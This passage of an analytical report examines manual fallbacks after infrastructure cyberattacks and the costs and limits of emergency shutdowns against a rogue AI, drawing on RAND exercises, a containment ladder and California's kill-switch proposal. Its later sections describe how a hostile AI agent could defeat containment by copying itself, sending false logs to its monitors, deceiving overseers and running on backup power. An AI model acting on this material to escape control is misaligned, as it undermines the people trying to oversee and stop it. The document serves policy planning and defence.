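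A week later Hydro said most of Extruded Solutions was running at 70 to 80% of normal output, but its building-systems unit had almost stopped. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by 5 April most of the company was producing at or near normal levels, although reporting, billing and invoicing were still late. Awen Collective's *Cyber Attack on Norsk Hydro* (2019) says that the parts still working by hand at about that time were 85% as effective as usual, but it is a security firm's blog post, which is weaker evidence than the company's own notices.

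Output figures understate how much Hydro depended on its computers. If a plant makes 95 tonnes instead of 100 but needs twice the working hours, its output falls by only 5%, while its output per hour falls by more than half. A company can pay for the extra hours for a few weeks. BloombergQuint put the total cost of the attack at more than $60 million and reported that Hydro's insurance had paid $3.6 million so far.

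Hydro's factories could run by hand because their production was not directly connected to the group's computer network. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, adds that they could not have continued for long, because they had no access to customer lists or order books. The hospital pharmacist would have the same trouble. She may remember every dangerous combination of drugs, but she can't check a prescription if the only record of what the patient already takes is on a computer that isn't working.

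Workers at Norsk Hydro took manuals out of filing cabinets, and former employees who knew the older processes came back to help. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* draws on an account by Microsoft, which assisted with the recovery. Staff photographed paper warnings and sent them to other sites by phone, and local printers produced notices. Hydro therefore still relied on a telephone network that other companies ran with their own automation. It is hard to say how much the former employees contributed, since nobody seems to have compared plants with and without their help.

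### French refrigerators in 2026

In the early hours of 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controls across France and raised the temperature. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) includes smaller shops such as butchers among the 700. The heating also caused 15 fires, according to *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026).

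The shops had to throw away their fresh and frozen food. One chain, Intermarché, reported losing tens of millions of euros in a single day. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* cites a French government report that puts food losses for all the chains in the same range. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, while some Iranian media called the accusation baseless.

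A manual fallback would have needed someone present but no difficult skill. Anyone with a thermometer could have noticed the heat and cut the power, and a closed freezer stays cold for many hours after it is switched off. Officials have not said what fallback the shops had, but six hours of heating at night suggests that many had nobody there to use one. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* explains that such controls let a shop supervise its refrigeration without keeping anyone permanently on site.

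Attackers tried the same thing at several French blood banks three weeks later, but failed. TechRadar reports that people quickly noticed the rising temperatures and corrected them, so the blood service had no serious problems. The comparison is a little unfair to the shops, since the blood service could learn from the October attack and may have faced a smaller one.

The shops' decision not to staff their buildings at night was reasonable. If each of the 10,000 French supermarkets paid one person €20 an hour to watch the refrigerators for eight hours every night, the total would be about €584 million a year, far more than the tens of millions that the October attack destroyed. A separate thermometer that rings the manager's phone would cost very little by comparison, but it would need to be independent of the refrigerator's controls and internet connection.

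In November, after researchers found weaknesses in British-made refrigeration controls, British companies took thousands of the devices off the open internet before any attack. The manufacturer disputes how serious the weaknesses were. Eastern Eye's *A hidden weakness in supermarket fridges put Britain's food supply at risk* reports that some companies unplugged the internet cables and told staff to monitor the temperatures themselves. The refrigerators kept cooling automatically, so staff took over only the monitoring. The whole operation lasted about three weeks.

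### Conditions for working by hand

The Ukrainian breakers and Hydro's smelters had controls that people could operate without the company network. Of the things that helped in these cases, manual controls would be the most reliable in a widespread failure, because a hand switch works just as well when many other companies are in trouble. Newer plants may lack them, though. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

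Nobody appears to have counted how many substations, waterworks or factories still have working manual controls. Owners are under pressure to replace old equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects organisations with old technology and little money to fall behind and become more attractive to attackers, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's 2026 annual review. An owner who acts on that warning may scrap a panel of hand switches along with the insecure computer behind it. A new controller can have a hand switch, but the buyer has to ask for one and pay for it.

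Knowledge disappears more slowly than equipment. A plant automated in 1995 could still employ a few people in the 2030s who ran it by hand when they were young. As Bainbridge warned, though, they might be badly out of practice. Field crews may keep the skill longer if they switch breakers by hand during maintenance. In a long failure, younger staff could learn from the veterans, but a retired engineer who worked at three plants can help at only one at a time.

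The damage was also limited in all three countries. Most French supermarkets were still selling food on the morning of 12 October, and Hydro's employees had electricity at home. A crew working by hand needs fuel, telephones, spare parts, food and wages, all of which now depend on automation elsewhere. If each is available on 99% of days and shortages occur independently, the crew has everything it needs on 95% of days (0.99⁵). If a wide failure cuts the availability of each to 70%, the crew has everything it needs on 17% of days (0.7⁵). That percentage would be higher if the shortages tended to fall on the same days, but it could not exceed 70%.

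A failure across many sectors could be deliberate. In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that hostile states were already placing themselves inside technology that supports critical infrastructure, where they could cause mass disruption during a conflict (ITPro, *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*). TechRadar mentions a coordinated attack on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota in August 2026. Although that attack affected only one service in one state, the utilities might all have needed the same experts in the same week.

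Outside help would probably run short first. Hydro had Microsoft and other specialists working with its own staff around the clock. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, according to The Independent, or about four a week. If 204 organisations needed help on the same day and specialists worked through them at that pace, the last one would wait a year. The wait would probably be shorter, because private firms do much of the recovery work and an emergency would draw in more people. But specialists would also have to travel to many sites. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many industries at once, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

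### What officials recommend

In 2025 the NCSC advised every organisation, "from local coffee shops to providers of critical national infrastructure", to plan how to continue without its IT and how to rebuild it quickly. SC Media UK reports that the centre also told business leaders to prepare physical copies of their plans for responding to an attack. This is sensible, because staff can't read a plan stored on a locked computer. But a manual fallback needs more than a paper plan that tells staff whom to call. Someone still has to do the physical work, such as closing a breaker, and the people named in the plan may never have tried it.

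The centre also recommends designing systems that recover quickly. According to Tripwire, this includes using software to rebuild a damaged system automatically from a clean version. A company that could rebuild its systems in an hour would not need to run by hand for a month. Automatic rebuilding would not help if the rebuilding software or the computers it runs on had also failed. A company that trusted it completely would also have less reason to keep its hand controls.

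In November 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, repeated the general message that organisations should prepare for disruption and make sure they could maintain essential services, as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. The government is also paying for more automation. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build an automated defence system for the whole country.

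It is not clear how many organisations have followed the advice. According to Professional Security's *Comments on NCSC 2025 review*, the NCSC sees more organisations able to continue when an attack gets through, but the article gives no number. techUK reports from the 2026 review that certificates for basic security rose by almost 20% in a year and enrolment in a service that warns organisations of threats rose by 52%. However, a company could have both and never have worked without its computers. There seems to be no published figure for how many organisations have tested a manual fallback. This gap is serious because Peter Connolly, a security consultant quoted by Professional Security, is surely right that a paper plan needs rehearsal.

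In the United States, the most detailed argument for fallbacks is Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which RAND published in July 2026. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He borrows this idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, with little slack to catch errors. Hydro's factories had some of that slack because they could work for a while without the company network.

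Jackson advises infrastructure operators to keep backup means of communication or older manual methods in case they can no longer trust their AI. He accepts that these may be expensive to maintain and less efficient. RAND's own crisis exercises, in which players respond to an imagined AI emergency, identified missing fallbacks as a weakness. This finding is useful as expert opinion, but a tabletop exercise can't measure how long a real waterworks would run by hand.

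He also thinks resilience could give a country an advantage over its rivals, even if it adopted advanced AI later than they did. In an example with invented numbers, AI brings one country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents that cost 96, so it gains 4 a year. A second country starts ten years later, when the first is 40 ahead, but it is more resilient and loses 5% less to accidents. Its accidents cost 91.2 a year, so it gains 8.8. It catches up by 4.8 a year and overtakes the first country after a little more than eight years.

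The argument works well only when accidents cost almost as much as AI is worth. If they cost 20 instead of 96, the first country gains 80 a year and builds up a lead of 800. The second country closes that lead by only 1 a year, so it needs 800 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents are cheap. The fallback also has a cost, which would cancel the whole advantage in the first example if it reached 4.8 a year.

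A fallback that is worth its cost to a country may not be worth it to the company that pays for it. A power company that keeps hand switches and trained crews pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the hospitals and waterworks it supplies. Jackson describes a related problem, in which firms hesitate to protect themselves because a less careful neighbour could pass its troubles on to them anyway. Advice alone is unlikely to solve either problem, so regulators may have to require fallbacks or help to pay for them.

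### How far the successes can be trusted

On an optimistic reading, people are better at running things by hand than anyone had reason to expect. Ukrainian crews restored power within hours, and most of Hydro kept producing while 35,000 people were locked out of the network. Neither company had to replace everything its computers did. Manual work only had to be good enough to keep essential operations going, and they postponed invoicing. The British refrigerator operation also suggests that companies can set up a new fallback rather than rely on one left over from an earlier age, since they arranged one within weeks using staff and thermometers.

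Pessimists can answer that the power and metal companies succeeded by relying on equipment and knowledge they already had. Each time a plant replaces a hand-operated panel or an old operator retires, the next crew has less to work with, so the fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. A success may speed this up if managers conclude that their staff will always cope. The British case only partly addresses this worry, because reading a thermometer is easy and the refrigerators were still running automatically.

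The optimists have the better evidence for failures that last days or weeks and affect one company or region. Neither side has a real test of a failure that lasts months and affects many services, when crews would compete for the same fuel and experts. The pessimists are probably right that old equipment and skills are declining, but nobody has measured how fast, and the rate may differ greatly between a rural substation and a new automated warehouse.

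A power company could measure much of this by running one district by hand for a weekend each year, with the automation ready to take over if anything went wrong, and counting the people it needed. If one district took 12 people and the company had 40 districts, it would need 480 trained people to run them all by hand over the same weekend. If it had only 300, it could keep 25 districts going, and could plan in advance to put those with hospitals first.

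## What an emergency shutdown of digital systems would cost

The power company could choose a mild weekend for its rehearsal and switch the automation back on if something went wrong. A government that shuts systems down to stop a machine adversary can't choose the date, and the adversary may be running on the same computers that hospitals and police use. The shutdown would hurt both sides, so the government has to judge which it would hurt more.

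### The shutdown test

A shutdown helps only if it reduces the adversary's capacity to do harm by more than it reduces people's capacity to respond. Suppose that an adversary could do 100 units of harm a day if nobody resisted, and that people with working machines can prevent 70 of them. The harm actually done is then 30 a day. The table compares two possible shutdowns, with invented numbers:

| Situation | Harm the adversary could do | Harm people can prevent | Harm done each day |
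|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Shutdown that reaches most of the adversary's machines | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Shutdown that misses most of them | 70 | 25 | 45 |

People lose 45 units of capacity in either shutdown. If the adversary loses 60 units, the daily harm halves. If it loses only 30, because most of its copies run elsewhere, the daily harm rises by half.

A shutdown itself also harms people, such as patients whose treatment depends on the systems that stop. If that adds 20 units of harm a day, even the more successful shutdown raises daily harm from 30 units to 35. It could still be worthwhile if it were short and ended the attack for good. Ten days at 35 would total 350 units of harm, about as much as the attack would do in twelve days if people left everything on.

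Ending the attack permanently would be difficult if the adversary can copy itself. If its copies double every week, a shutdown that destroys 90% of them leaves enough to return to the original number in 3.3 weeks. Destroying 99% extends this to 6.6 weeks, so eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining copies gains people less than a month. That extra time might be enough to repair the weakness the adversary exploited, but only if the people doing the repairs still have their tools.

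A hurried shutdown could also do much more damage to the defenders than to the attacker, because hospitals and banks would obey an order to disconnect while an adversary running on stolen accounts would not. The earlier threshold for switching a system off did not include the defenders' loss of the means to fight back.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has tried out this decision on people who might one day have to make it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government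 experience, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, so the players have to guess their goals.

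In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most likely to be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they thought the government's ability to do this was poor. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk and had no list of what to disconnect first. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors instead, but categories such as "energy" were too broad to identify specific systems to disconnect. They also knew that their emergency measures would do economic and social harm, but not how much, so they could not estimate either side of the test.

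Any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that build and run the machines, including some abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a hijacked system might ignore a software command. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights, which seem justified because a remote switch in every car and robot would attract attackers and tempt governments to misuse it.

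Players also wanted different responses depending on who was to blame. If China had launched the attack, they would prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI had done so, they would need China's help to stop it spreading. They therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is a good argument for narrow shutdowns, which a government can order before it knows who is responsible.

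In every run, some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI. A broad shutdown might remove that defence along with the attacker. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so a government might have no reliable way to send the shutdown order.

A role-play like this can show what decision-makers don't know and what they ask for first. It can't show how likely a rogue AI is, whether a shutdown would stop it or how many people would die, because the designers made up the attack and nobody switched off a real system. The players' wish for a shutdown across four runs is also weaker evidence than it might seem. All four groups received nearly the same scenario, and in Smith and colleagues' summary of its first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems. The scenario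 less easily explains why nobody could say what to unplug, since several players had held senior government posts.

### Three last resorts

In the second turn, the players' ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, examined the drastic end of that range in a separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He supposes that a rogue AI has spread around the world and is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people or to the survival of governments, and he considers three measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly on its own.

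The most violent way to shut down digital systems is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. This option would make sense only if a pulse would destroy the machines an AI runs on and people could survive losing their own.

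Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. The country's contiguous area is only about 5% of the world's land, so covering all of it would take roughly 900 to 1,800. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. Even if they did not, the pulse would hit hospitals, waterworks and the power grid as hard as the adversary, and perhaps harder, because a data centre's owner can shield it in advance and few hospitals have shielding. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so people would face a loss of electricity like the one Denkenberger's group modelled. It is hard to imagine this option passing the shutdown test unless the alternative were extinction.

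A global Internet shutdown is less destructive and can be reversed, but it relies on the adversary needing the network to spread, coordinate its copies and reach its targets. That is a reasonable assumption in most of the scenarios discussed so far, including Karnofsky's, but not for an AI that already controls a factory or a fleet of robots from on-site computers.

The main obstacle to a worldwide shutdown is that nobody owns the Internet or has a switch for it. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which can send traffic around a gap. National shutdowns are easier. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's Internet providers to disconnect, and nearly all did so within hours. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the direct loss over five days at about $90 million, or 3 to 4% of the country's output for those days.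 At that rate, a worldwide shutdown would cost around $10 billion a day. The true cost would surely be much higher, because the OECD left out losses in businesses such as tourism and online trade, and people now use the Internet for far more than they did in 2011.

Losing the ability to repair systems may be worse than losing money. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its own data centres from the Internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools its engineers needed to repair it, so some had to go to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed them down. A worldwide shutdown would put every security team in a similar position on the same day, without email, cloud services or a supplier to call. Teams with a capable AI model on their own machines, as Hugging Face had in July 2026, would be better off.

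The adversary's copies would keep running wherever they had electricity, though they could no longer coordinate over the Internet. When people restored the network, any surviving copies could coordinate again. A shutdown therefore gains little unless defenders use the time to find the copies, which would require searching each site separately.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools built only to find the rogue AI and disable it or deprive it of computing power. People's own machines would keep running, so this would damage their capacity to respond far less than the other two options. It assumes that developers can make a tool capable enough to defeat the rogue AI but limited enough to stay under control. A tool without tight enough limits would be a second uncontrolled AI, and the rogue AI might take over and use one that was too weak.

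Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when someone released a computer worm called Welchia, apparently to remove another worm, Blaster, and repair the weakness Blaster exploited. Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, including one at Air Canada. Welchia had no intelligence, and Blaster did not resist it. A tool sent after a rogue AI would have a much harder job, and its makers would have less chance to test it.

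All three options are responses to an adversary that has already spread everywhere. Before that point, people could try less damaging measures. The order matters because people can reconnect a network after an hour if a shutdown does no good, but a nuclear detonation is irreversible.

### Cutting the power to one building

Turning off a single data centre should do much less harm than any of Vermeer's options. In 2025 another RAND team, led by Elika Somani, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which recommends that governments and developers plan how to detect a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain it. The plans need to cover all three, because a government can't contain a loss of control it hasn't noticed, and an official who notices one may lack the authority to act.

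Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, take up the practical side of containment in the United States. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise and cheapest to the bluntest and most costly:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
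| Voluntary disconnection from the network and cancelled passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shutting down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal powers |
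| Cutting off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs abroad |

Officials would reach the last option only after all the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable adversary would try to cause those failures by deceiving the people who could stop it or by feeding them false data.

Their main example is far less dramatic than Vermeer's. A medium-sized firm customises a leading developer's model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has licensed the model but controls neither the customised agent nor the machines it runs on. The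 agent is in one identifiable place, and it does not threaten civilisation so severely that officials would ignore the law.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to such a system fast enough. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop it would be through the courts. Disconnecting the building from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

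Because of backup power, a shutdown could at first harm the public without affecting the adversary. Suppose a hostile software agent runs in a data centre that has diesel for 48 hours and shares a substation with 40,000 homes. If the utility can disconnect the data centre only by switching off the whole substation, the homes lose electricity at once, while the agent keeps running for two days. Officials would also have to stop fuel deliveries to prevent it from running longer. Cutting the power would work eventually, but the agent could use the two days to copy itself elsewhere.

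The biggest limit on this approach is that, as Colgan and colleagues accept, a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other machines faster than people can find it and order one. Such an agent could also hide in many more buildings, including smaller ones, than the few with enough computing power to train its model.

A better switch would be inside the building, disconnect the batteries and generators along with the grid, and have to be operated by hand. The neighbours would keep their electricity, and an intruder on the network couldn't disable the switch remotely. But a rented data centre has many tenants, and one of them might be the company that runs the pharmacist's prescription software. Unless that company kept a second copy elsewhere, her hospital would lose most of its capacity because of an agent it had nothing to do with. Officials would therefore need a list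 of tenants as well as a list of buildings.

### California's emergency shutdown proposal

California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, has considered giving officials clearer power to act. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch, an emergency shut-off for a model, and that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

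SB 1047 addressed the harm a shutdown could cause more directly than much of the later debate did. It would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so other people's copies of an open-weight model would have kept running.

The 2026 order raised the question of whether a switch was technically feasible and would be effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, warned that a switch might not be feasible.

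The resulting recommendations appeared in November. The official summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that companies develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, gives more detail:

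- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
- The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.
- The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

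An order that takes effect before a court reviews it would remove one of the delays that worried Colgan and colleagues. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure fits the shutdown test quite well, because it pushes officials towards measures that leave people's own capacity intact. For example, they might block a model from operating other software but let the pharmacist keep using it to check prescriptions. But the rule limits the measure only by whether it removes the threat. It would be better if officials also had to estimate how many people depend on the model and what they would do without it.

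The proposal is weaker on adversaries that have already left their developer's machines. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. In the example of the hacking agent, the developer is unable to contain the agent rather than unwilling, so the state would have to send its order to the customer or the data centre, which might be in another state or country. Three weeks before the recommendations came out, Colgan and colleagues complained that policy proposals concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how anyone would do it. California's proposal improves on this because it would make developers demonstrate that they can shut down the models they run themselves, but it does much less for the other rungs of the ladder.

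Such a demonstration could also measure the disruption a shutdown would cause. If a developer switched a model off for an hour with advance warning, customers could report which services failed and whether they managed by hand. An hour-long test would not show what runs out after a week, but its results would be a better basis for an emergency order than no figures.

CalMatters reports a recommendation to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This would be a large improvement, but perhaps still too slow for an emergency shutdown, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days.

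None of this will become law unless the legislature passes it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January.

### Whether extreme scenarios mislead

Sceptics can object that planning for a global rogue AI distorts the discussion. Nobody has needed to shut down a country, or even a city block, to stop an AI system. Hugging Face ended its intrusion by cutting off network access, and OpenAI's staff stopped the September training run by hand. Both measures were cheap, and people outside the companies hardly noticed them. A government that prepares for a global catastrophe might buy the wrong equipment, or order an enormous shutdown out of fear when a much smaller one would do.

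This objection holds for most incidents, and it is a strong reason to start with the most local measure. A security team that can isolate one machine within minutes will usually do more good than a government with power over the entire Internet. Local measures are so much less disruptive that even an unreliable one is normally worth trying first.

The record is less reassuring about rare cases. Even if people had contained 50 incidents in a row locally, the chance that the next one would escape them could still be almost 6%, because at that rate a run of 50 successes would happen about one time in 20. The incidents also came from a particular generation of models, and more capable ones may be harder to contain. In both of the 2026 cases above, the company that owned the affected systems was willing to act. The hacking agent described by Colgan and colleagues would defeat local containment,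 without being especially intelligent or widespread, because the people who could stop it did not know about it or had no authority over it.

Planners can therefore prepare for cases like that one without deciding how likely Vermeer's catastrophe is. The most useful preparations are fairly modest. They include an up-to-date list of large data centres and their tenants, a legal power that works within hours, switches that cut off backup power, and a way to contact operators if the telephones fail. These measures would also help in a larger emergency, though they would be unlikely to stop an AI that had already copied itself around the world.

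Preparing for a broad shutdown is harder to justify, because a shutdown would cost more and officials might order one too readily. If they had the power to order one, they would need to know beforehand which services must stay on. Manual fallbacks like those used in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro would reduce the harm, but a national shutdown would force everyone to rely on them on the same day.
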